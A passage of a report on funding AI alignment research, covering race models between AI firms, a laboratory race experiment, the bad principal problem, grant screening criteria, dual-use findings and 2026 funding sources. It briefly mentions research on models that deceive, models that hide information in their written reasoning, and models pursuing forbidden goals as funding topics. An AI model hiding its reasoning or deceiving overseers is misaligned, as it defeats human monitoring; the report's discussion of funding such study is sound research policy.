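More recent models distinguish between kinds of safety research that the 2022 paper treats alike. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, described earlier, two firms avoid danger if they *pace*, advancing only as fast as the safety threshold rises. Pacing is worthwhile for each firm only if it expects the other to pace too.

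Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are more likely to pace if the threshold rises quickly, and less likely to do so if crossing it is not very dangerous. In the version where the danger is constant above the threshold, two cutoffs decide the outcome:

only racing is stable if danger rate < (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

racing is no longer stable if danger rate > (1 − *g*) × α

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, which appear in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. The yearly danger rates are invented.

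| Effect of alignment research | Danger rate | *g* | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.5 | Pace |
| Crossing the threshold becomes half as dangerous | 0.6 | 0.5 | Pace or race |
| Crossing the threshold becomes a third as dangerous | 0.4 | 0.5 | Race |
| Half as dangerous, and safety progress speeds up | 0.6 | 0.75 | Pace |

In the third row, alignment research removes two-thirds of the danger but leads firms that used to pace safely to race. At a danger rate of 0.4 a year, the chance of disaster within five years is 86%. In the last row, research that raises the level of capability people can safely handle brings the firms back to pacing.

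For a funder, this counts in favour of work that lets developers use more powerful systems safely, and against work that only reduces the harm from going too far. Many projects do some of both. The model also depends on firms knowing the danger rate and responding to it precisely. If a false sense of security led them to believe that a rate of 1.2 was 0.4, they would race even though the true rate was 1.2.

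Fudenberg and Koh also show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. A company that keeps its best models internal for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Rules that require companies to disclose what their internal models can do would make it easier for them to trust each other.

Gan reaches a more encouraging conclusion about safety work. In the 18-month scenario described earlier, three companies race because each gains from arriving first and bears only part of the danger it creates. Even so, making every company spend 25% of its computing on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on research would extend the 18 months to 69 months and lower the chance to 4%.

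Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. According to Gan, the audits can reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but they leave each company with as much reason to race as before. They could also contribute to a false sense of security if the public assumes an audited company is developing AI at a safe pace.

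Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms compete. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes two remedies from their work. A company that credibly commits to moving more slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too, and a government project that puts safety first could make private firms more cautious. A company's promise to slow down is weak evidence of commitment on its own, because the company can drop it once a rival pulls ahead.

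A funder might hope to help by supporting the most careful company, but this can also go wrong. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their computing between safety and performance. The developers face a *safety tax*, the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one that performs equally well:

odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × (safety computing)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

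*A* measures how productive safety research is, and α (defined differently in Fudenberg and Koh's model) measures how well safety improves with more computing power. A high θ means a heavy safety tax, because each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. Suppose safety and performance both improve with the square root of computing power. A developer that doubles its computing power for both then lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by about 16% if θ is 1.5, but raises them by about 19% if θ is 0.5.

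Jensen and colleagues found that a modest subsidy for a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the world less safe, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. A subsidy so large that the rivals can't compete makes a safe outcome almost certain. They found these patterns by solving their model for many sets of values, but did not prove that they always hold. They studied cheaper computing, which helps one company, whereas a published alignment method is available to all, so the warning applies mainly to grants that support a single developer.

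### A race in the laboratory

Experiments on these ideas are scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people for a simple game. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose Unsafe, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

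The experiment found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe between those facing a maximum risk of 60% and those facing 90%. If risk compensation were strong, the 60% group should have chosen it more often. The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not statistically clear beyond the first round. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict these choices.

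The opponent's moves mattered more. When the players were level and a person had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the person's odds of switching to Unsafe by 80% to 90%. People who fell behind also tended to take more risks, although this was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, so other researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on them.

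The results suggest that making technology safer may not lead competitors to take much more risk, which is mildly reassuring for alignment funders. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk. In a real race, a catastrophe would also hurt the rival and everyone else, and companies have far more at stake than the participants did.

### When the developer is the danger

If an AI developer intends harm, better alignment makes the harm easier. Guest and colleagues call this the *bad principal problem*, where the *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. Their main example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance or to entrench its power.

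Alignment can help a repressive government by making its AI systems more useful and less likely to turn on it or cause an accident. A ruler who can't trust AI systems to obey still needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order. A method that made the systems dependable would remove that obstacle.

Better alignment still protects against ordinary misuse by outsiders, because the developer wants the system to refuse their harmful requests. But an outsider who obtains a copy of the model can retrain it to follow their wishes instead. In 2023 Guest and colleagues wrote that retraining could take only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade hardware, far less than building a powerful model from scratch.

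The bad principal problem is therefore most serious when hostile groups can build or obtain powerful models, and when an alignment method works for any goal the developer chooses. The agency's instruction-following proposal is one such method. A hostile government could also use deception tests to learn which of its systems it can trust. As with other effects, the agency should count only the harm that its grant makes possible.

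A funder can subtract a method's expected harm from the risk it would remove. Suppose a method would remove 30 points of risk through ordinary developers, but there is a 10% chance that the grant would lead a hostile government to use it, which would add 50 points. The expected harm is 5 points, so the net risk reduction is 25 points before any deduction for capability uplift. If the chance were 60%, the two effects would cancel out.

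Most remedies are outside the agency's control. Governments can refuse licences to developers likely to be malicious and block their access to large computing clusters. They can also limit the open release of the most powerful models, punish misuse as a crime, and prepare society for attacks, for instance by fixing weaknesses in computer systems. The agency does, however, have some influence over how researchers share their findings.

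These remedies can conflict with efforts to slow a race. In Gan's model, companies that all published their capability findings immediately would slow to a safer pace, because none of them could get ahead. But in practice, published findings also reach foreign rivals, some of which may be malicious. Similarly, Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting computing power can concentrate power in a few organisations. If one of those organisations later became a bad principal, fewer competitors could resist it.

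People will also disagree about who is a bad principal. Guest and colleagues chose examples that almost everyone would condemn, but they note that misuse could also include harm by a developer who sincerely tries to act ethically but gets it wrong. A neighbouring state may see a defence agency that buys alignment research as dangerous, even if the agency's own government considers it a responsible user.

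## How funders screen and shape grants

A funder that expects a project to do some harm can subtract that harm from the benefit, reject the project if the harm exceeds a fixed limit, or ask the team to change the project to reduce the harm. These policies can lead to different decisions on the same proposal.

Project D, one of the five invented projects, costs $10 million, removes 40 points of risk and speeds up AI by 80 hours. At a λ of 0.25 points per hour, the speed-up adds 20 points of risk. Suppose the agency funds anything that yields at least 1.5 net points per million dollars, and that most of D's speed-up comes from a training method the team plans to publish. If the team keeps the method private and the agency pays another $1 million for outside researchers to check it, the speed-up falls to 20 hours. The risk reduction also falls, to 32 points, because fewer developers use the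 results.

| Policy | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the harm | 40 − 20 = 20 points, or 2.0 per $m | Fund D as written |
| Refuse projects that add more than 10 points | D adds 20 points | Reject D |
| Change the project | 32 − 5 = 27 points, or 2.5 per $m | Fund the new version |

A change is worth making if the harm it avoids exceeds the benefit it loses plus what the extra money could achieve elsewhere. Here it avoids 15 points of harm, which is more than the 8 points of benefit it loses plus the 1.5 or so points that the extra $1 million could have bought elsewhere. If λ were 0.1, the change would avoid only 6 points of harm, so the agency should fund the original. If λ were 0.6, the original would do more harm than good, but the new version would still remove a net 20 points. The agency should therefore look for changes before it subtracts harm from benefit, or it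 may reject a project that the team could have fixed.

### When a firm limit makes sense

With a limit of 10 points, the agency forgoes the 20 net points that D would have delivered, so the limit needs a good justification. One possible justification is that some harm is irreversible. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. For most technologies some number of nines is enough, but they argue that existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once". That is a strong reason to keep lowering the risk, but a weak reason to refuse D, because D's benefit is also a lower chance of permanent catastrophe, and refusing it leaves the total risk higher.

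Irreversibility matters more when the agency can learn by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 90% chance of removing 20 points of risk and a 10% chance of adding 100. Funding it now would remove 8 points on average. If a year of study would reveal which case is true, but the delay would lose a quarter of the benefit, waiting would remove 13.5 points on average. The agency would do better to start at once if the team could undo any harm as soon as it appeared. But nobody can withdraw a method that other people have copied, so a firm rule against publishing before a review is easier to defend than one against funding.

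Another justification is that estimates of harm are unreliable. If D's true harm is three times the agency's estimate, it is 60 points, which exceeds D's benefit. Project C removes 30 points and adds 5, so it would still do more good than harm if the agency had made the same error. The agency could therefore fund only projects whose benefit is more than three times their estimated harm. This rule also guards against a selection effect, because the proposals that look best after subtracting harm from benefit will tend to be those whose harm the agency has underestimated.

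However, a limit on estimated harm is no more reliable than the estimate. A limit works better when a reviewer can observe whether a team has kept to it, as with a ban on releasing code that makes training cheaper. The limit should also cover all of a team's grants together. Otherwise the team could split D into four projects that add 5 points each, and all four would pass.

### What real programmes ask

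*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the related foundation Good Ventures. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, on grants of up to $1.5 million. It later announced awards worth $10.9 million, which went to 11 projects according to the news site ExecutiveGov. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has archived the call.

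The call excludes proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. This rule doesn't limit how much a project can improve capability. A tool for understanding a model's inner workings would still qualify if it improved safety directly, even if it did more to help engineers build stronger models. A LessWrong announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, describes the rule too broadly, as excluding research with large side effects on capability.

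The agency's instruction-following proposal would probably fail NSF's rule, since most of its safety benefit comes from a better chatbot. The deception proposal would pass, because NSF wanted better ways to monitor systems for unsafe behaviour. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a project to stop malicious users from bypassing a chatbot's safeguards would not have qualified, even if it did little to speed up AI.

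NSF usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts, who judge its "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". NSF's examples of broader impacts are all benefits, including American economic competitiveness, so a reviewer could credit a project for making commercial AI more useful. The criteria don't mention neglectedness or possible harm from the research.

At the first stage, reviewers for Britain's Alignment Project considered whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The guidance does not mention capability uplift. Innovation overlaps with neglectedness, but a team can have a new idea in a crowded field, and routine testing may be neglected because it isn't new. The guidance mentions "potential risks" only under feasibility,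 next to the timeline and budget, so it probably means risks to the project rather than harm the research could cause.

One of the 60 funded projects shows why this gap might matter. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, to make the results of training easier to predict and steer. The UK AI Security Institute reports that they will also test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, developers could build equally capable models with less computing power. The project may still be a good one, especially as companies already work hard on faster training and might soon find the same improvement. But with an explicit criterion, reviewers would have had to estimate the effect on capabilities.

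The institute does ask about neglectedness in another programme. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, seeks research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. This makes the counterfactual share an entry requirement. Applicants have an obvious reason to claim they meet it, so the agency would also need to ask other funders and companies.

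Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months in its technical *Request for Proposals* (2025). Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and new applications closed in April 2025, apart from a grace period for late ones. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starring its favourites and marking topics that faced a higher bar with daggers. It warned that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew well. The call states no general criterion for capability uplift, neglectedness or downside risk.

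Some of these considerations did influence the choice of topics. According to the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy chose *encoded reasoning*, in which a model hides information in its written reasoning, partly because other researchers had neglected it. For work on misbehaving models, the funder asks for cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excludes simple mistakes because developers will probably fix those as they make models more capable. Like NSF's exclusion, this directs money away from problems that ordinary progress will solve.

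But the guide also welcomes some capability gains. It suggests using knowledge of a model's internals to bring out its full abilities during safety tests, and says a strong version of this technique could improve the model's performance by removing "noise" from its weights. The purpose is sound, because a test that misses a dangerous ability is misleading. But the technique would also give companies a better product, which the guide does not count as a drawback.

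Coefficient Giving's separate *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work does cover harm, listing "project risks" among its criteria. The funder assesses whether applicants have identified the most important ways their project could fail or backfire, and can decide which deserve attention. Projects need not be free of risk, so the criterion is closer to subtraction and mitigation than to a limit. The agency could use almost the same wording for technical research.

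| Programme | Amount | Status | Capability uplift | Neglectedness | Downside risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m planned | Archived | Partly, through the exclusion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27m | Closed, with a similar 2026 round unlikely | Not mentioned | Indirectly, as innovation | Only under feasibility |
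| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | About $40m | Closed in April 2025 | No general criterion | Influenced the choice of at least one topic | No general criterion |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | First grants usually $200,000–$2m a year | Closed in January 2026 | Not mentioned | Not a listed criterion | Yes, as "project risks" |

A funder can also screen projects through its choice of subject. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supports work on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Few companies do such work, so the choice of subject favours neglected research, but it is a poor guide to how much a particular project would speed up AI. Schmidt Sciences, which may give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026, has run its own funding call, SAFE-AI. Both organisations also belong to the coalition behind the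 Alignment Project, where each funder can score applications by its own criteria. Either could therefore mark down a proposal because it would speed up AI, even though the shared guidance doesn't mention that concern.

Reviewers may consider issues that a funder's public documents don't mention. For example, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes placements at the funder that include interviewing outside experts and assessing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects it might seek out. But applicants can't supply evidence on a criterion they don't know about, and outsiders can't tell whether reviewers applied it.

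### Assessing a proposal

Guest and colleagues recommend asking how far a project would reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, how far it would increase them, and whether anyone could prevent the increase. For the deception proposal, the agency might answer that the test cases would help developers catch deceptive models before release. The main harm would be false confidence in detectors that work only on small models. To reduce this harm, the agency could require the team to report how each detector performs as models get larger. Guest and colleagues similarly suggest requiring all alignment researchers to state which hazards they have addressed and whether they expect their method to work on more capable systems.

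None of the three questions covers what would happen without the grant, even though neglectedness is the main reason Guest and colleagues give for favouring risk reduction. The agency should add a question about this. Otherwise, it could give a high score to an excellent safeguard that a company is about to build anyway.

Guest and colleagues also suggest ways to get better answers. A funder can ask outside experts to advise on its plans or look for flaws in them. It can make applicants explain in detail why their project reduces risk, then have a critic attack the explanation, which is called *red-teaming*. It can publish its approach so that a wide range of people can criticise it.

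A red team is most useful if it has a specific task. The agency could ask an engineer with product experience to spend a week working out how a company would make money from the team's results. If the engineer finds an easy way, the project probably has more capability uplift than the applicants said, and a lower counterfactual share. If a review costs $30,000 and grants otherwise achieve 2 points per million dollars, each review uses money that could have achieved 0.06 points. Reviews are then worth funding if one in every hundred prevents a mistake that would lose at least 6 points.

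Experts may favour their own subject, work for a company that would benefit, or become attached to a proposal they helped to write. NSF barred employees of its two philanthropic partners from joining any proposal, even unpaid, and made the award decisions itself while the partners observed. In the Alignment Project, a research sponsor spent up to four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its application, but an independent panel then assessed the result. Those weeks are a good time to reduce a project's harm, because the team can still change its plan.

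Publishing criteria also has a drawback, because applicants learn what to write. This is a bigger problem when applicants can meet a criterion by making a claim, such as "low capability uplift", than when they must provide evidence, such as test results with and without the method. A funder can publish what it will measure and still choose reviewers whom applicants cannot influence.

The agency keeps some control after it makes a grant. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly, after the work is done, and requires reports on agreed milestones. With the same arrangement, the agency could stop paying if an early experiment sped up AI development more than expected. That would limit further harm but would not recall anything the team had already released.

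### Holding back dual-use findings

A *dual-use* finding is one that could both reduce large-scale risk and speed up progress towards dangerous capabilities. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some of these findings only with people who work directly on safeguards. They say that Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed an interest in arranging such exchanges.

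They also warn that this will often be a bad idea. Other researchers need the details of a finding to check it and build on it. A mistake in a secret method can survive for years, and people who rely on the method may believe a system is safer than it is. Academics also need publications for their careers, so a strict condition could drive away good applicants.

In an invented example, publishing a finding in full would remove 30 points of risk and speed up AI by 40 hours. Sharing it only with safety teams would keep 60% of the risk reduction, because fewer people could use and improve the finding. It would still cause 20% of the acceleration, because some details would leak.

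| λ (points per hour) | Net points if published | Net points if shared privately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 17.2 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 13.2 |

Private sharing is better only if λ is above about 0.38. The result also depends on where the acceleration comes from. Many people who develop safeguards work for the companies that build the most capable models. If they tell their colleagues what they learn, secrecy prevents little of the acceleration and gives a few large companies an advantage over everyone else.

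Researchers can often separate the useful part of a finding from the dangerous part. For example, a team studying deception in models could publish its test results and detectors but restrict the procedure for making a model deceptive. It could also let outside researchers inspect the full method under a confidentiality agreement, which would preserve some of the scrutiny lost by restricting it.

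The agency should agree on any such condition before work begins, and someone outside the team should decide whether it applies. Existing grant terms may limit the options. NSF requires every project to submit a public summary of its outcomes, which it posts unedited. The summary can be brief enough to leave out technical details, but a team could not keep the whole project secret. The Alignment Project asks applicants how they will share their findings, but its guidance does not cover when they should withhold them.

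### When the most optimistic funder decides

A careful agency may reject a harmful project that another funder then pays for. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people or organisations share aims, each can take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether the action is good. The action happens if any one of them goes ahead, so the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be too favourable.

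Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would add a net 10 points of risk, and that several equally careful funders who want the same outcome judge it independently. Each funder's estimate of the project's effect has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a funder pays if it estimates that the project would reduce risk. A single funder has about a 16% chance of funding the project by mistake. With five funders, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With ten, it is about 82%.

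Consultation can correct much of this. If the five funders average their estimates and act on the result, the errors partly cancel and the chance of funding the project falls to about 1%. Requiring all five to agree would be even stricter, but it would also block many good projects. If the project would instead remove 10 points, all five would approve it only 42% of the time, whereas their average estimate would be favourable about 99% of the time.

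Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group share their evidence and reasoning, or accept a collective decision such as a vote. A funder that cannot consult the others can require a higher estimate before funding a project. In the example, if each of the five funded the harmful project only when its estimate was above about 8 points, the chance of the project being funded would return to 16%.

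The unilateralist's curse is a serious concern only for projects that might do substantial harm and that one funder can afford alone. It is a poor reason to delay the deception proposal if the main danger is wasted money. Holding back may also come too late for the instruction-following proposal, because AI companies are potential funders too, and several already pay for such work.

Talking to other funders also helps with ordinary errors, because one may know that a company is starting the same project or that the applicants omitted an important weakness from their proposal. But consultation cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If half of the variance in the five estimates comes from a common source, such as a shared adviser, the chance that their average is wrongly favourable rises from about 1% to 10%. Funders should therefore write down their estimates before they talk, and consult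 different experts where they can.

Consultation also cannot settle a disagreement about values, or bind a company or foundation that refuses to take part. Two funders may fully understand a project and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about λ. They can at least look for a version of the project that both would accept, such as one that keeps a training method private.

Some programmes share information with other funders. NSF let its philanthropic partners see anonymous reviews and summaries of panel discussions. In its AI governance call, Coefficient Giving asked applicants for permission to show their proposals to other potential funders, and said more than 20 philanthropists wanted to hear about grants it recommended. It preferred to leave projects under $200,000 a year to other funders, but it accepted small proposals that others had rejected.

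Such arrangements help good projects find money, but they also give a harmful project more chances to find an optimistic funder. The agency should ask funders that rejected a project why they did so. If they thought it might speed up AI, the agency should take that into account. It can learn little about the project's risks from a rejection for being too small or outside a funder's remit. When the agency itself turns down a project because it might speed up AI, it should tell other funders if the applicants have agreed.

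## How the next best project changes as funding grows

A funder that starts with the highest-ratio projects, as Guest and colleagues advise, will gradually run out of them, because each grant goes to the best one left and other funders are choosing from much the same list.

### Working down the list

The five invented projects from the comparison of ranking rules show how this happens. Suppose the agency funds them in order of ratio. The table gives the running totals after each grant for two values of λ, the points of risk that each hour of faster progress adds.

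| Newest project | Total spent ($m) | Ratio of newest project | Ratio of whole portfolio | Total net points, λ = 0.25 | Total net points, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 3.2 | 18.0 | 15.9 |
| C | 18 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 43.0 | 33.9 |
| D | 28 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 63.0 | 25.9 |

The *marginal ratio* is the ratio of the newest project. The *average ratio* is the ratio of the whole portfolio, which is total points removed divided by total hours of acceleration. After $28 million, the agency has removed 89.5 points and sped up AI by about 106 hours, so its average ratio is 0.84. The average falls more slowly than the marginal ratio because it includes the early grants, which had higher ratios.

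### Where to stop

If λ is 0.25, all five projects have ratios above λ, so each one lowers risk on balance and the total keeps rising to 63 points. If λ is 0.6, the total peaks at 33.9 points after project C, because project D adds 8 more points of risk than it removes. The agency should stop at $18 million and save the other $10 million or spend it on something else.

An agency that looked only at its average ratio would miss this. After it funds D, the average is 0.84, still above 0.6, and the portfolio still lowers risk by 25.9 points, so reviewers of the whole programme would call it a success. If the agency funded three more projects identical to D, its spending would reach $58 million and the average would still be just above 0.6, but the portfolio would lower risk by less than 2 points, down from 33.9 before D.

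The same thing can happen inside a single grant. Suppose the first $6 million of project C removes 24 points and speeds up AI by 8 hours, while the last $4 million removes 6 points and speeds it up by another 12. The whole project removes 1.5 points per hour of speed-up, but the last $4 million removes only 0.5. If λ is 0.6, that is too low, and the agency would do better to offer the team $6 million.

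The less harmful acceleration is, the further down the list the agency can go:

| λ (points per hour) | Spending at which to stop ($m) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 28 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 18 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 8 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 |
| 4 to 10 | 1 |
| Above 10 | 0 |

These are upper limits, because money usually has other uses. Suppose the agency could get 1.5 net points per million dollars from something other than alignment, such as computer security. With λ at 0.25, it should skip project E, which yields only 0.49, and fund the other four. With λ at 0.6, it should skip E and D and spend $17 million.

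The agency could also save the money. Suppose λ is 0.25 and it has $10 million left after funding C. Project D would remove a net 20 points now. If the agency waits a year, it might receive a $10 million proposal as good per dollar as project B, worth 27.5 points. If no such proposal arrives, it can still fund D. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, as in the Center for AI Safety's models, waiting is better only if the chance of such a proposal is above two-thirds.

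A government agency may lose any money it hasn't spent by the end of the year. If λ is 0.25 and nothing better is available, that is a reason to fund D. But if λ is 0.6, D adds risk, so it is better to hand the money back.

### When a falling ratio is a warning

A funder whose ratio falls from year to year may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the agency has $8 million and funds E, A and B. A foundation arrives later with $10 million and funds C, the best project left. The agency's average ratio is 3.2 and the foundation's is 1.5, so an auditor who compared ratios would rate the agency higher. But with λ at 0.25, the foundation does better, getting 2.5 net points per million dollars compared with the agency's 2.2.

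A falling ratio suggests bad judgement if the funder turned down better proposals. A reviewer can check this by comparing the weakest grants in a round with the strongest proposals rejected in the same round. Comparing this year's grants with last year's mostly shows that somebody has already funded the best of last year's ideas.

The British government's Alignment Project gives a rough idea of how long a real list might be. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 41 of the 101 shortlisted teams got no funding. At the average grant size of about £450,000, funding those 41 would have cost roughly another £18 million, or $25 million. Coefficient Giving expects to commit that much to AI safety and related work every nine days in 2026.

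After that, the fund would have had to go back to the 700 or so applications that reviewers rejected at the first stage. Some of those were probably good projects that didn't suit this fund. Some of the 41 may also have fallen short on quality, which would leave even fewer projects worth funding. Still, a fund that looks heavily oversubscribed may be able to absorb only a modest amount of extra money before it has to lower its standards.

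### When the list changes

So far the list has been fixed at five projects. In practice, researchers keep having new ideas, and a funder can pay for the conditions that produce them.

Suppose somebody proposes a sixth invented project, F, which costs $10 million, removes 35 points and speeds up AI by 10 hours. Its ratio is 3.5, so it goes between A and B. With λ at 0.6, an agency with $28 million can now fund E, A, F, B and C and leave out D. The agency's average ratio is 2.3, up from 1.9 when it spent $18 million on the old list, and its total net risk reduction is 62.9 points instead of 33.9.

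The agency might pay to create a project like F. Suppose a $2 million training programme has a 50% chance of producing a team that could run one. On average, the programme and the project together cost $7 million and remove a net 14.5 points, or about 2.1 per million dollars. That beats project C, which yields 1.8 at the same λ. But if the team needs two years to get started, the 20% yearly discount cuts the figure to about 1.3. The agency should then fund C first, and the training programme before anything like D.

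Training can also have side effects that this sum leaves out. If the new researchers take jobs improving products at AI companies, the programme may speed up AI without producing any team. The agency can check where earlier trainees went before it pays to train more people.

Shortages have the opposite effect and push money down the list sooner. Suppose projects B and C both depend on the same senior researcher, who can lead only one of them this year. The agency chooses C because it removes more risk. With no one to lead B, the agency now reaches D after spending $13 million on E, A and C, instead of $18 million, even though D is no better than before.

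Mentors are scarce for a similar reason. If a senior researcher spends a fifth of a year mentoring three trainees, and one of them then does five years of safety work at half the mentor's productivity, the field gains the equivalent of 2.5 years of the mentor's research in return for 0.2. But nearly all of that gain comes later, and a field that tries to grow very quickly can run out of mentors long before the trainees are ready to replace them.

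Access to computing power can also limit the list of projects, because some need more than a university can afford. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give its grantees "AI resources" as well as cash. According to its job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the person hired to make these grants will also help safety organisations use those resources productively.

Better AI research tools could lengthen the list of projects if they help people find promising ideas or make previously impossible experiments practical. If they only make existing projects cheaper, the agency gets through the same list with less money. If all five projects cost half as much, the agency reaches D after spending $9 million. The ratios don't include cost, so they stay the same, and with λ at 0.6 the agency should stop after spending half as much as before. Cheaper research helps a funder short of money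 much more than one short of good projects.

### Whether people or money are scarce

In early 2026, some prominent people in the field thought that talent, not funding, was the main limit on AI safety. In February, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published, and summarised the memos that attendees wrote for the event. The organisers reported broad agreement on this point.

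That conclusion came from the memos, so there is no count of how many people held it. In the questionnaire, 58 people each picked up to three fields that should get significantly more money or effort. Only 15%, or about nine, picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States.

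This is weak evidence that alignment research had already received the funding that was easiest to spend well. The organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The same critic suspected that people had understood the question about extra resources differently. Some may have imagined a growing budget and voted for nearly everything, while others may have imagined a fixed one and marked some areas down to make room. People who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk from misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

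"Talent" can also mean different kinds of people. One respondent cared much more about recruiting experienced people who could start and run organisations than about junior programmes. The respondent also thought most existing fellowships worked as internships for AI companies. If that is right, another $10 million for fellowships would do little about the shortage, while the same sum might persuade a few established researchers to leave well-paid jobs and start new organisations.

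Money can still help when people are scarce. When OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, the fund could support about a dozen more teams that were ready to start, so money was the limit there, at least for a while. A funder can check whether money is its own limit by asking whether it could name the extra grants it would make if its budget doubled tomorrow. If it would first have to find people to apply, it needs applicants, and perhaps staff to look for them.

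### New money in 2026

Much more money may be on its way. The largest new source is Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic shares could reach charities.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns, and may add more if the share price rises enough. About half its staff have joined a donation programme in which Anthropic gives up to three shares for each one they pledge. The seven cofounders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

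| Source | Value | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic had transferred the shares but announced no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic staff and matching shares | About $70 billion | Staff had pledged shares that most could not yet sell or give |
| Anthropic's cofounders | $112 billion | They had made a pledge that they can revoke |
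| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | It had approved about $1 billion in grants and paid part of it |
| Britain's Alignment Project | £27 million | It had awarded grants to 60 projects |

The first two values use the share price on 23 November, and the cofounders' figure uses the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares. The three Anthropic channels add up to more than $250 billion, over a hundred times what foundations may give to AI safety in 2026. But this total is the value of shares, and nobody knows how much of it will go to alignment research. If donors gave away 5% of the first two channels each year and 2% of that went to alignment, the field would gain about $144 million a year. If 10% of the donations went to alignment instead, it would gain $720 million.

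None of this money will arrive immediately. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell, and the cofounders up to a year, though some of their shares may be released sooner. Canelakes notes that staff may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but have no annual payout requirement. The cofounders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients of their pledges, which are not legally binding.

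Anthropic has already given or promised smaller sums, including $50 million for charities around San Francisco and $200 million for research on AI and jobs. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to causes such as a food bank and a winter shelter. Anthropic has also promised $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI. These may all be worthwhile, but none of them lets the agency fund alignment projects further down its list.

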